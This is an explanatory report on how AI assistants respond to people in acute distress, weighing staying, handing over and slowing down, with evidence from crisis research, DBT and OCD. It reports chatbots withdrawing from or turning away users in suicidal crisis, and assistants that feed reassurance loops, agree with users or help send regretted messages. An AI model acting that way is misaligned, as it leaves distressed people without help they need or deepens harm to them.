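# AI assistants and people in acute distress: instant replies, delay and handover to human help

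## Acute distress and an assistant that always answers

Acute distress is a short period in which emotion overwhelms a person's usual ways of coping, with or without thoughts of suicide. People in that state have long turned to friends, family, doctors and telephone helplines. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many have also turned to AI assistants, general-purpose chat programs that answer within seconds. Companies built these programs mostly for questions, writing and office work. Clinicians, researchers and the companies themselves now disagree about whether an assistant should keep talking to a user in crisis, hand them over to a person, or slow the conversation down.

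In an invented case, Jo is awake at 2 a.m., four hours after her partner of six years ended the relationship. Her heart is racing, she has half-written a long message to him, and once or twice she has thought that it would be easier not to wake up. She could ring her closest friend, who has to be at work by seven. She could contact a crisis line, where trained volunteers or staff talk by phone, text or chat with people in emotional crisis (such as 988 in the US or Samaritans in the UK), but she isn't sure she is in enough trouble to count. She could wait for morning. She could also open the AI assistant on the phone in her hand, which she used that afternoon to plan a week of dinners.

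### What acute distress covers

Public discussion of AI and crisis is mostly about suicide, but Jo's night is more typical of what brings people to an assistant. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had used an AI system during a mental health crisis. They defined a crisis much as it is defined above, as distress that overwhelms a person's capacity to cope, often but not always with suicidal thoughts or self-injury. About 40% of the respondents described trouble in a relationship as the trigger, such as a bereavement, an infidelity or a family fight. Another 28% described an existing condition getting worse, and 25% a general sense of being overwhelmed. Four people (8%) said they had turned to the AI while actively suicidal. The accounts show a wide range of crises, but the percentages are a poor guide to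 how common each kind is. The respondents came through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a US charity, and only people who had used AI in a crisis could take part.

Many of these states involve high arousal, the bodily and mental agitation of fear, anger or despair. Attention narrows, action feels urgent, and there is often an urge, a pull towards a particular act. Jo's strongest urge is probably to send the message. A man eight months sober who has just had terrible news may feel an urge to go to the nearest shop that sells alcohol. Someone humiliated in a meeting wants to resign tonight in an email copied to the whole department. Someone having a panic attack may feel an urge to ask repeatedly whether it is a heart attack.

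Some of these acts are much easier to undo than others. Jo can apologise for a cruel message, and an employer will sometimes let a resignation drop. One drink may or may not become a relapse. A suicide attempt can end a life. A rule that suits the angry employee could therefore be bad for someone in danger, and the same person can be both within one conversation. The states also differ in how long they last, which affects how much waiting could help.

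### What an assistant changes

Samaritans (2026), the UK crisis-line charity, lists the barriers that instant access to a chatbot removes: stigma, cost, language and culture, and a lack of available services. It also reports that more than half a million people referred to the National Health Service's talking therapies in 2025 never reached the top of a waiting list to start treatment. Waiting lists are less relevant to Jo, because at 2 a.m. she needs someone or something to answer her rather than a course of therapy.

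The assistant replies in seconds and at any hour. Another message costs her nothing beyond any subscription she already pays for. She also doesn't have to wake anyone, which matters a lot to people at risk. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the psychologist Jennifer Lockman describes people who are seriously thinking about suicide as believing that they are a burden on others. Unless she reaches a company's cap on heavy use, she can continue the conversation as long as she likes. She can ask forty times, in different words, whether he ever loved her, and get a patient answer each time.

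None of these features is wholly new. Samaritans' listeners are available day and night, and people can write the same thing in a diary as often as they like. AI assistants are new in combining all these features in a program that replies. Of the 53 people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed, 47 said conversational AI was always or often available to them in a crisis, while more than half had never tried a helpline. One wrote that turning to ChatGPT took the least effort.

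Older sources of help also have limits that nobody designed as safety measures. A friend gets tired and suggests sleep, a crisis line call ends, and a therapist has another client to see. These limits could leave a person alone at a terrible moment, but they could also interrupt a conversation that was going round in circles. An assistant has no such limits unless a company builds them in, and companies have tended to treat constant availability as a kindness. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains a model reply to a user who prefers AI to people. The reply encourages the user to turn to other people, but it also includes the line "I can be here anytime you want to think out loud".

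Most use is brief, at least among the young. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report drawing on Reuters, OpenAI found that teenagers spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% had used it for more than three hours at a stretch. We can learn little about acute distress from the daily average, since a teenager who chats for five minutes on most days and until dawn on one very bad night would barely change the average.

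### How many people

*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had gone to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users with severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. These uses include many calm conversations about sleep or stress, so we can learn little from these figures about crises.

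The best-known figure for users in crisis comes from OpenAI, which in October 2025 estimated what share of ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put weekly users at 800 million, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied that total by OpenAI's estimated share to get numbers of people.

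| What OpenAI counted | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, out of 800 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (a wider count, which adds implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

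OpenAI points out that some people fall into more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The total would be between 1.2 million people a week, if the rows overlap fully, and just under 3 million, if they don't overlap at all.

The 1.2 million in the first row is OpenAI's estimate of how many people had conversations containing certain explicit signs, based on its detection, not of how many were in danger. OpenAI acknowledges that detecting a useful share of such rare cases means accepting some false alarms. If its detector wrongly flagged only one in 2,000 of the users who showed no such signs, that would be about 400,000 people, a third of the whole estimate. OpenAI published no error rate with the 0.15% figure, so the actual share of false alarms could be higher or lower. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes a comparable detector for its assistant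 Claude that flags fictional scenarios about suicide along with real disclosures. Flagging both makes sense when the result is a banner offering a helpline, but it makes the flags less useful for counting crises. Anthropic doesn't report what share of users are flagged.

The figure also leaves a lot out. The user count excludes people who have suicidal thoughts but write of no plan or intent, and people who only hint. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) acknowledges that some risk shows only across several messages, or across separate chats that each look harmless. The table doesn't cover panic, rage or the urge to drink. Jo might not be in it either, depending on what she typed. Nobody outside the company can convert the weekly count into a yearly one. The yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people returned every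 week, to more than 60 million, if each week brought entirely new people.

The figure of 1.2 million a week shows that the question of how an assistant should behave in these moments comes up at least hundreds of thousands of times a week. It is not evidence that ChatGPT makes people suicidal, since people in every state of mind will use a product with 800 million weekly users. Ajmani and colleagues cite an estimate that 12.8 million US adults seriously considered suicide in 2023. Compared with that, 1.2 million a week worldwide looks unsurprising, perhaps even low.

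OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer figure for this share. Its May 2026 update on sensitive conversations reports better test results but no prevalence, and NPR used the 2025 data when it wrote in September 2026 that more than a million weekly users discuss suicide and self-harm. The number of users has grown since 2025. IT之家's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026) reports an August statement from OpenAI that more than a billion people use ChatGPT, but does not specify that they use it weekly. If they do, and if the share is still 0.15%, the weekly number would now be around 1.5 million. Both assumptions are guesses, and OpenAI warned in 2025 that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed.

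### Four things that can be delayed

When a person in acute distress is talking to an assistant, the advice to "slow down" could mean any of four things.

Delay could mean putting off the harmful act. For example, a man who is eight months sober decides not to buy anything before noon tomorrow and goes to bed. Almost everyone wants this kind of delay, but people disagree about how to achieve it.

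Delay could apply to the assistant's reply. For example, Jo types her first message and the app makes her wait ten minutes or tells her to come back in the morning. A mild version of this may already exist. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in September 2025 OpenAI began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a question before answering it. The company said it wanted to apply its safety guidelines more consistently. Any added wait was a side effect and probably short.

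A third possibility is for the assistant to reply immediately but delay reassurance. Suppose a man in a panic asks for the sixth time whether he is dying, though his doctor has checked his heart and found it healthy. The assistant might suggest that they wait a few minutes together and see how the fear changes. It would reassure him again later, or not at all.

Finally, an assistant can reply at once but delay carrying out a request. Suppose the humiliated employee asks an assistant with access to her email to write her resignation and send it. It can talk about the meeting straight away, and even write the draft, but leave the sending until after breakfast. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude* describes a similar example from the study, in which the AI drafts a confrontational message for a person going through a difficult patch with a partner.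 The person sends it word for word, and so may have done something they would not have done alone. Anthropic estimated that roughly one conversation in 6,000 had severe potential for this kind of distorted action. That rate covers conversations of every kind, so it doesn't show how often this happens to people who are upset at 2 a.m.

The last three of these are deferrals, in which the assistant postpones a reply, a reassurance or a requested action. The first is something the person does, and an assistant can influence it only indirectly.

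Evidence that urges pass supports delaying the act, but it doesn't establish that an assistant should delay its replies. If research proved that the urge to drink fades within an hour, a person trying to stay sober would have an excellent reason to put off drinking for an hour. Delaying the reply would help only if he were less likely to drink while waiting alone than while talking to the assistant. The opposite is at least as plausible, since a conversation may help him get through the hour. In that case, replying as fast as possible would be the best way to delay the drink, and a policy of slow replies would undermine that delay.

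The case for deferring reassurance depends on the idea that a person who gets it every time never learns that the fear would have faded without it, and so comes back for more. That reasoning fits the man with the healthy heart, but it doesn't obviously fit someone telling anybody about suicidal thoughts for the first time, who may say more if the answer is warm. Similarly, if a trial found that people regretted fewer angry emails after an enforced wait, that would support holding the employee's resignation overnight, but it wouldn't be evidence for or against comforting her in the meantime.

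The same error can be made in the opposite direction. Evidence that callers to a crisis line came to harm because they waited too long for an answer would strongly support replying to Jo immediately, but it would not support helping her finish and send the message.

Real products make the evidence harder to interpret because the bluntest measures delay several things at once. An app that locks a user out for the night stops the replies, the comfort and the drafting of messages, but the user can still reach the alcohol, the phone and the ex-partner's number. If people did better or worse under such a lock, a study that recorded only the outcome couldn't show which of the missing things had made the difference.

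## Three views: stay, hand over or slow down

People who write about AI and crisis disagree about what Jo's assistant should do. Some want it to keep talking to her ("stay"). Some want it to get her to another person as soon as it can ("hand over"). Others worry about what she learns from always getting an answer, and would have it hold some answers back ("slow down"). The three positions don't belong to organised camps, and most of the people below accept much of what the others argue.

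### Stay

One argument for staying is that if the dangerous part of a crisis is short, help that comes tomorrow may come too late. At 2 a.m. the assistant may also be the only help Jo is willing to use. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, argue that continuing to talk openly may weaken a suicidal impulse and encourage a lonely person to keep asking for help. They cite a review which found that clinicians who ask about suicide do not plant the idea and may weaken it. They also cite a meta-analysis of nearly 50 years of trials, in which treatments that addressed suicide directly did consistently better than treatments that avoided the subject. This evidence comes from clinical care, so it makes it plausible, but does not show, that talking about suicide with a program is also safe.

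Judd and colleagues also fear that users will feel rejected. Many people take their troubles to a chatbot because they expect it not to judge them. If a user types something she has never told anyone and the replies turn cooler and more formal, the fear is that she will read the change as stigma. Research on mental illness links stigmatising encounters to a fear of further rejection, which leads people to hide the illness and makes them less likely to keep up with treatment. A clumsy withdrawal by an assistant could therefore discourage her from opening up again, perhaps to a doctor.

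An assistant can withdraw from a conversation while remaining polite. Judd and colleagues had therapists play distressed clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model roughly on a par with GPT-4o mini and so well behind the assistants of late 2026. The model nearly always expressed sympathy and recommended getting support, but as clients disclosed more, it became less likely to invite them to continue. Busy people also end conversations this way, offering sympathy and a recommendation without asking anything further. Because the therapists were acting, the study measures departures from clinical practice, not whether a real user would have felt dismissed.

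John Torous, who directs the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, made the complaint more bluntly in *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*. He told Hepburn that chatbots usually respond to a suicidal crisis with "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else". He was describing the products of early 2025, and he only partly supports staying, since he also thought the models were not yet ready for people in crisis. Hepburn was also turned away when she wrote to Anthropic's Claude as someone in a suicidal crisis. A notice told her that she had reached her message limit until 1 p.m. and might be able to continue on another model. She reasonably concluded that a chatbot should have some response to an emergency even when the user has run out of messages.

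In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) built the same preference into a test of AI models. Safety tests on suicide and self-harm have mostly rewarded models for refusing, but they write that in these conversations "refusal is not the desired behavior". They score an empty reply zero because "silence is not a safe default for a user in crisis". Clinicians specified what each reply should contain. Depending on the conversation, a good reply recognises the crisis, shows compassion and points to particular sources of help. It also de-escalates, which means lowering the person's arousal and the immediate danger during the conversation.

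In Jo's case, an assistant that stayed would answer her first message within seconds. It would respond to the break-up and to her remark about not waking up, and ask her plainly whether she is thinking about suicide. It would give her a crisis number and tell her she could keep typing whether or not she used it. It would keep replying if she were still writing at 4 a.m. It would probably also suggest leaving the message to her ex until daylight.

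The assistant may not be good enough to be left with Jo. Samaritans warns that chatbots can sometimes give harmful advice and even encourage self-harm, and a long conversation gives a model more chances to go wrong. Supporters of staying can partly answer this by pointing out that sending Jo away leaves her with her phone and a half-written message, not with a therapist, and the assistant only has to be better for her than that. Rein and colleagues also count pointing to human help as part of a good reply, so in their version the assistant can stay without becoming her only company. This answer works only if models are good enough and the conversation doesn't replace a call she would otherwise have made.

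### Hand over

Ursula Whiteside is a clinical psychologist who runs Now Matters Now, a suicide-prevention nonprofit, and has had suicidal thoughts herself. She told the psychiatrist Allen Frances in Psychiatric Times' *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025) that she wants chatbots to act "less like 'therapists' and more like bridges". She says that people overwhelmed by suicidal thoughts can see only one way to stop the pain. They struggle to remember having coped before, and they don't realise that they probably won't feel this strongly in a few days, or even a few hours.

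So the task is to get the person through a short stretch with someone else's help. Whiteside proposes that the assistant first judge urgency by working out whether the person is overwhelmed and planning to act today or has thoughts that come and go. If they were planning to act today, it would say something like "Let's get you through the next 10 minutes", offer to connect them to 988, and share calming steps while they were on the line. The more distressed the person was, the more directive the assistant would become about human contact. It would also say every time that it is a machine and that human connection matters.

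Whiteside's calming steps are called Stop, Drop, and Roll. The person stops anything that adds to the danger, including drinking. Then they "drop" into something that settles the body, such as paced breathing, cold water or sleep, and "roll" back towards another person or a healthy distraction. An assistant could coach all of this by itself, so Whiteside's position is closer to staying than it first sounds, though she differs on where the conversation should lead.

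Samaritans argues for human help because an AI cannot "hear the crack in your voice" or listen for the things a caller wants to say but can't. It believes that human connection can save lives and that AI cannot replace it in a crisis. Whiteside counts reducing access to means among the most effective strategies for preventing suicide. A friend in the room can help do that, while a chat program can only ask Jo to. A friend can also stay the night or drive her to a hospital. Samaritans and Whiteside both run services staffed by people, so they are not neutral, but they also have direct experience of a great many crises.

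Because Jo's thoughts come and go and she has mentioned no plan, an assistant built for handover (moving a person from the assistant to a human helper) would start by asking who she might talk to, rather than with the urgent script. When her closest friend came up, it might help her write a two-line text that is easy to send at 2 a.m. and answer at six. Samaritans recommends using chatbots this way, to help people prepare what to say to someone they trust. The assistant would also tell Jo that she doesn't have to be sure she qualifies for a crisis line before contacting one. If she then wrote that she meant to act on her thoughts, it would stop exploring options and immediately offer to connect her to a human helper.

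She might still say no, for fear of being a burden. Whiteside describes suicidal people who go further, setting up an AI "therapist" and instructing it never to refer them to anyone. Each new push towards a helpline risks making such a user feel that the assistant is backing away, an effect that Judd and colleagues describe.

Whiteside replies that the handover should be warmer, with a direct transfer instead of a number on a screen. She also wants chatbot companies to help fund services like 988 so that somebody is there to answer. If a user asks the assistant to be their therapist, she would have it decline and help them work out who in their life they could talk to. That could well persuade someone who is hesitating, but it would do less for someone who has firmly decided to speak to nobody tonight. With that person, the assistant could repeat itself, or keep them company and try again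 later, which is roughly what the first group wanted.

### Slow down

Critics who want more delay are mostly thinking about weeks and months of use, and rarely about a single night of acute distress. In *AI Chatbots and the Erosion of Therapeutic Discomfort* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), the therapist Mrs Cohen warns that clients may come to sessions wanting fast answers and constant validation, and may feel frustrated when therapy requires them to slow down. Treatment "is not meant to be frictionless", she writes, and a chatbot should not become the place where a client "seeks reassurance every time discomfort arises". Friction here means any step, wait or limit deliberately built into a system to slow its use.

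Behind this complaint is a theory of learning that therapists use for anxiety and for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), a condition in which unwanted thoughts drive people to repeat acts that relieve the distress. The man with the healthy heart who keeps asking whether he is dying makes a good example:

1. He feels a flutter in his chest and it frightens him.
2. He asks whether he is having a heart attack.
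3. The answer is that it's very unlikely, and his fear drops.
4. Because relief followed the asking, he is more likely to ask next time. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement: a behaviour grows stronger because it takes away something unpleasant.
5. He never finds out what would have happened if he hadn't asked. The fear would probably have faded and no heart attack would have come, but he gives the credit to the answer.

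Most of the argument rests on the last step, which psychologists have explained in two ways. On the older account, a patient has to stay with the fear until it wears off. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) sets out the newer account, in which the man still links a flutter with death but builds a competing memory of safety from the gap between what he predicted and what happened. An answer within seconds interrupts either process, because it comes before the fear has worn off or he has seen whether his prediction comes true. Exposure and response prevention, the best-supported psychological treatment for OCD, therefore has patients face what they fear while holding off from whatever usually relieves them, including asking for reassurance.

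Zaboski and colleagues use the term "therapeutic friction" for the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that this learning needs. The amount of friction depends on how soon an answer comes, how completely it settles the doubt, how closely it fits the particular fear, how much money or effort it takes to get, and how many times the source will give it. An assistant can be extreme on all five. If its answer doesn't quite fit the doubt, the user can rephrase the question until it does. Zaboski and colleagues compare this with herring gull chicks, which peck harder at an oversized painted beak than at a parent's real one.

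In *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?*, the psychiatrist Elias Aboujaoude described to Hepburn how other people ordinarily limit reassurance-seeking. When a man with OCD keeps asking his partner whether the stove is off, the partner stops answering after three or four rounds, and the man begins to feel embarrassed. With a chatbot, he has no embarrassment to stop him. One of Aboujaoude's patients, a perfectionist about travel, used to spend three or four hours planning a business trip. Since he discovered chatbots, it has taken him 10 to 12 hours.

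People with OCD have noticed the pattern too. In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) analysed 100 posts about AI from an OCD forum on Reddit. Thirty-one described using AI for a compulsion, mostly to get reassurance, to confess something or to have a decision made. One person had moved all their reassurance-seeking to ChatGPT and suspected that their friends now thought they were better. Others asked how to stop. A few disagreed, including one who wrote that AI reassurance always ended the spiral. Both accounts can be true in OCD, because a compulsion brings relief first and trouble afterwards. But Barkhuff coded the posts alone and did not sample them at random, and people who post on such a forum often already know that therapists discourage reassurance. The posts show that the pattern exists, but they can't show how common it is or that AI made anybody's OCD worse.

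Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that no study has tested whether reassurance from an AI interferes with this kind of learning. They infer it from families, where symptoms often worsen and treatment tends to work less well when relatives keep answering the same anxious question. *The comfort paradox in emotional AI*, an opinion article by Anish, Cherian and colleagues (2026), applies the argument to anxious adults in general and suggests that intentional delay and time-limited support might weaken the loop. The most direct evidence it cites is a correlation between heavy use of calming or distraction apps and higher anxiety, which we'd also expect if anxious people simply used those apps more.

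An assistant that slows down would probably treat Jo no differently at first. It would answer her opening messages immediately and take the remark about not waking up as seriously as any other assistant would. But when she asked for the tenth time, in new words, whether her ex had ever loved her, it would not weigh the evidence again. It would point out that they had been over this several times and that each answer had helped for only a few minutes. It might suggest that she leave the question for half an hour and see what happened to the feeling. It would also hold off on polishing her message to him. Zaboski and colleagues offer a useful test, which is to ask how the person knows when to stop. Someone seeking reassurance stops when they feel a certain way rather than when a task is finished, and Jo's question about love has no other natural end.

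The best objection is that the theory was made for false alarms. Waiting can teach the man with the healthy heart that he was safe, but nobody should find out by waiting whether a suicidal person will act. Jo's loss is real, and she may need comfort more than a lesson about uncertainty. An assistant that treated her grief as a compulsion would be wrong and rather cruel.

Zaboski and colleagues concede most of this. They write that friction "is not intrinsically therapeutic" and that an environment that never answers is not a good one. They think their case is strongest for OCD, which according to Barkhuff affects about 2.3% of people in the US at some point in their lives. They also propose that the patient and a clinician work out the delays together, in small steps. The patient might begin by allowing one question with no rephrasing, then make minor decisions before consulting the AI, and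 later make them without it. The patient can also instruct the assistant to decline requests for reassurance. A company that imposed the same delay on every user would leave out the clinician and the patient's agreement. The delay might not stop the asking either, since a blocked user can open a new session or take the question to a search engine, a forum or a relative.

### A helpline with rules

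Therapists have long run a service meant to be available without feeding the loop. In dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), which the psychologist Marsha Linehan developed for chronically suicidal people, clients have weekly individual therapy and a group class in coping skills, and can phone their therapist between sessions. *Phone Coaching in Dialectical Behavior Therapy* (Chapman, 2019) quotes Linehan as writing that suicidal patients "must be told that they can call their therapists at any time". On its face, that is a strong endorsement of on-demand help at any hour.

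The calls, though, usually last only 5 to 15 minutes, as Chapman writes in *Phone Coaching in DBT (Part 1)* (2019), and nearly always concern which skill the client could use right now. *Possible Role and Function of AI Conversational Agents in Dialectical Behavior Therapy* (Liljedahl, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who calls with a strong urge to self-harm after a bad exam grade. The therapist first acknowledges how much work went into the exam, then plans the rest of the evening with the patient and, if the risk warrants it, helps put dangerous things out of reach.

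Therapists also ask clients to call early. Vaughn's training handout *Introduction to Inter-Session Contact* explains that a client doesn't need to be in crisis to make contact, because otherwise some clients would have to produce a crisis to get it. This is a problem for the second view, because an assistant that brings in a human only when the user sounds desperate makes desperation a condition of human contact, which DBT tries to avoid. Helping Jo text her friend on an ordinary bad evening wouldn't create that condition.

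In practice, "any time" has limits. Chapman tells clients that he goes to bed by about 10:30 p.m., that he may not hear the phone, and that he won't be much use if he does. He helps them plan which skills to try and which other people or crisis lines to contact when they can't reach him. Most clients call rarely. In one study he cites, fewer than half of a group in treatment for eating disorders called at all in 13 weeks. In another, four people made 79 to 143 calls each over six months, which was 56% of all the calls in the study.

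Chapman had one such client. The man rang several times a week, thanked him warmly and always seemed to feel better afterwards. Chapman enjoyed the calls until he noticed that they weren't becoming less frequent and that he had begun to dread seeing the man's number. They worked out that phoning had become the man's main way of handling any strong feeling, and they gradually cut down the calls while the man practised other skills. Chapman's first clue that something was wrong was his own irritation, which an assistant would not have felt.

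One rule goes much further than these and bars contact between client and therapist outside scheduled sessions for 24 hours after the client self-harms or attempts suicide. Chapman's reason is that if self-harm reliably brings a warm, attentive call from the therapist, the call may reinforce it and make another episode more likely. *First do no harm* (Lawson and Farquharson, 2025) recounts from Linehan's memoir that she came to believe the staff's efforts to help had reinforced her own suicidal behaviour when she was a psychiatric inpatient. Psychotherapy Academy's *The 24-hour rule in DBT* adds that coaching exists to offer the client an alternative to self-harm, and that after the act the client has, from their own point of view, already solved the problem, which leaves nothing to coach.

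As evidence for the rule, Chapman cites a study in which 60 people who repeatedly self-injured kept diaries for two weeks. Among those whose self-injury someone else knew about, receiving support afterwards predicted self-injury the next day. That fits the theory, but worse episodes may both attract more support and be more likely to be followed by another. *Reviewing the availability, efficacy and clinical utility of Telepsychology* found no randomised trials of what coaching adds to DBT. More frequent contact was correlated with greater satisfaction, fewer dropouts and a decrease in clients' psychosocial problems, but may not have caused them.

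The rule also has exceptions. Many DBT therapists don't apply it to adolescents, who may be worse at judging whether they need medical attention. Therapists can set it aside for a good reason, or take the call but keep it short and no warmer than usual. Chapman describes a client who found phoning him so embarrassing that a call after self-harm would probably have felt like a punishment, so for her a call might have discouraged self-harm rather than reinforced it. He still kept to the rule. Strictness can also do harm. Lawson and Farquharson interviewed eight people recruited because they had had bad experiences of DBT, and almost all described coming away with shame or lower self-esteem. Their complaints were about the treatment as a whole, and a sample chosen this way can't show how common such experiences are.

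The 24-hour rule is a poor model for an AI assistant. A DBT client knows about the rule in advance, has a therapist who knows their history, keeps their next scheduled appointment and can still ring a crisis line. An assistant that stopped replying when a stranger disclosed self-harm would impose the same silence without the arrangements that make it tolerable, and the stranger might be fifteen or need a doctor.

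DBT gives better guidance on what to do before anyone is hurt. One of Chapman's calls was similar to Jo's night. After a break-up, his client had urges to injure herself and to pursue her ex-girlfriend. He pressed her to distract and soothe herself. She answered that she was out of gas and terribly lonely, and they made no progress until he stopped pressing and asked why she didn't want to use the skills. They agreed that she had to ride out the urges and that she needed more support than distraction could give her, and they made a plan that got her through the evening. The three views did not conflict that evening, because he talked to her during the crisis, helped her put off acts she would have regretted, and took her need for support seriously.

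### Nobody argues for silence in a suicidal crisis

No clinician or researcher appears to argue that an assistant should withhold its reply from someone in a suicidal crisis. Aboujaoude wants friction in exchanges that have become circular and repetitive, but lists crisis management among the things any mental health tool should do well. Zaboski and colleagues want clinicians to ask patients how the AI responded to any mention of suicide, including whether it offered crisis resources. Barkhuff comes closest to arguing for withholding replies, suggesting that assistants might not answer questions a user keeps repeating and might pause interactions that have lasted for hours. She is writing about OCD, but a product that applied those two rules to everyone would eventually cut off a person in danger. One person in her sample hated AI but turned to it because they feared they might hurt themselves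 without some reassurance.

Everyone agrees that Jo's first message should get a prompt answer. They disagree about what the tenth answer should contain, how hard the assistant should steer her towards other people, and whether the message to her ex should wait.

None of the three views has solved the problem that very different people can type nearly the same words. Some people with OCD have frightening, unwanted thoughts of harming themselves and no wish to do it. If such a person repeatedly asks whether they might, reassuring them again keeps the cycle going. A suicidal person who asks the same question is disclosing suicidal thoughts. Liljedahl and colleagues make a similar point about phone coaching. Calling during an intense urge is skilful for a patient who can't yet bear the feeling alone, but it works against the treatment once the patient only wants to hear again that nothing bad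 will happen. The 17 Swedish DBT psychologists they interviewed worried less about whether an AI could sound supportive than about whether it could tell when support helps and when it makes the problem worse.

Human therapists often know their patients well enough to tell whether someone is suicidal or is seeking reassurance because of OCD. A general-purpose assistant may have only a few lines of text to go on. If it takes a person with OCD to be suicidal, it offers a helpline they didn't need and perhaps adds to their anxiety. The worse mistake is to take a suicidal person to be seeking reassurance, because the assistant may then hold back when they most need help. So when it can't tell, it should answer as though the danger were real. Slowing down is better kept for cases where the pattern of reassurance-seeking is plain or the user has asked for it.

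### The facts that would decide between them

The rest of the disagreement turns largely on questions that research can answer.

- How long do acute distress and urges last? All three views rely on the idea that they pass. If the worst is over in minutes, an immediate reply matters a great deal and a transfer that takes half an hour may come too late. If it lasts for days, getting Jo through the next ten minutes is only a beginning.
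- What helps a person through the worst minutes? Supporters of staying assume that conversation calms people. If going over the injury keeps someone angry or frightened, an assistant could stay with Jo until dawn and leave her no better off.
- Do people do better when they can get help at any hour? Crisis lines, and cards that promise patients fast access to a doctor, have offered this for decades. The learning argument predicts that some users would come to depend on such an offer, while the first two views predict that it would keep people safer.
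- How do AI assistants actually respond? A model that misses the danger, or that agrees with whatever the user says, would undo the case for staying, and it would be just as bad at deciding when to hand over or slow down.
- Do assistants lead people towards other people or away from them? Whiteside's bridge needs users who cross it. If a long talk with an assistant makes Jo more likely to text her friend in the morning, staying and handing over amount to much the same policy. If it makes the text feel unnecessary, they conflict.
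- What happens when designers build in a pause, a time limit or an ending? People might use the gap to calm down or to call someone. They might also open another app, or send the message that the assistant had been talking them out of.

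## How long acute distress and urges last

Advice to wait, whether for the morning or for an urge to fade, assumes that the distress or urge will pass. It usually does, but estimates of how long it takes range from under five minutes to most of a day. Much of this variation comes from researchers timing different things. Some asked survivors of a suicide attempt how quickly they had acted. Others sent questions to people's phones for days or weeks and recorded how suicidal thoughts and urges rose and fell, mostly in people who did not act on them. These measures are easy to confuse, and an assistant designed around the wrong one could pause when the person is most at risk.

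### How quickly people act

For *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (2009), Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues interviewed 82 patients at a hospital in Innsbruck within three days of a suicide attempt. Thirty-nine of them (48%) said they had made the attempt ten minutes or less after first thinking of suicide in that episode. A smaller group had been having such thoughts for at least a day.

*Characteristics of Impulsive Suicide Attempts and Attempters* (Simon, Swann and colleagues, 2001) studied 153 people in Houston, aged 13 to 34, who had survived nearly lethal attempts. In the study, 24% said that less than five minutes had passed between deciding and acting, and seven people said one second. According to *Duration of Suicidal Crises*, a page from Harvard's Means Matter campaign that lists a personal communication from Simon among its sources, another 47% of the Houston group acted within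 an hour, 16% took two to eight hours and 13% took a day or more.

Cáceda, Carbajal and colleagues (2020), in *Slower perception of time in depressed and suicidal patients*, found that 57 people who had recently attempted suicide fell into two clusters. According to ScienceAlert, people in one cluster had thought about suicide for less than five minutes and those in the other for more than three hours, so an average would describe hardly any of them. The time from decision to attempt split similarly, with about 40% reporting under five minutes.

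These results are less inconsistent than they look, because the studies count time from different starting points. When Deisenhammer and colleagues asked 82 patients about both, 48% had acted within ten minutes of the first thought and 74% within ten minutes of the decision. Some difference between the cities remains even when time is counted from the decision in both, since fewer than half of the Houston group acted within 20 minutes. The Houston group was younger and had made more dangerous attempts, but we can't tell from two samples whether either factor explains the difference.

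The first thought is also hard to date, because someone who has thought about suicide for years can still truthfully say that the thoughts before an attempt began five minutes earlier. Bryan, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid intensification of suicide risk preceding suicidal behavior among primary care patients*, followed patients of US military clinics for a year. Fifty-two reported suicidal behaviour, which here includes attempts that they or someone else broke off. Thirty of the 52 dated their first thoughts or plans to the same day as the behaviour, or later, but 21 of those 30 had reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour earlier in their lives. In a larger sample, *The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time* puts the same-day share at 60% of 2,274 people. In *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, 12 of 15 people who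 had attempted suicide called the decision sudden, although several had still been torn about it when they decided.

These findings also rely on people's memories. Deisenhammer and colleagues warn that survivors may play down or exaggerate what they did, not necessarily on purpose. Six and 12 months after patients joined their study, Bryan and colleagues asked them for dates. Nine people dated their first suicidal thoughts after the act, which may be accurate or a mistake. Evan Kleiman, a psychologist who studies suicidal thinking in daily life, calls retrospective reports "systematically biased".

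It's less clear whether people understate or overstate these intervals. They may compress a long, confused evening into a few minutes. But Cáceda and colleagues found signs that time felt slower to suicidal patients, especially attempters who had gone quickly from decision to act. If time also feels slower during the crisis itself, people could overstate short intervals, reporting three minutes as five.

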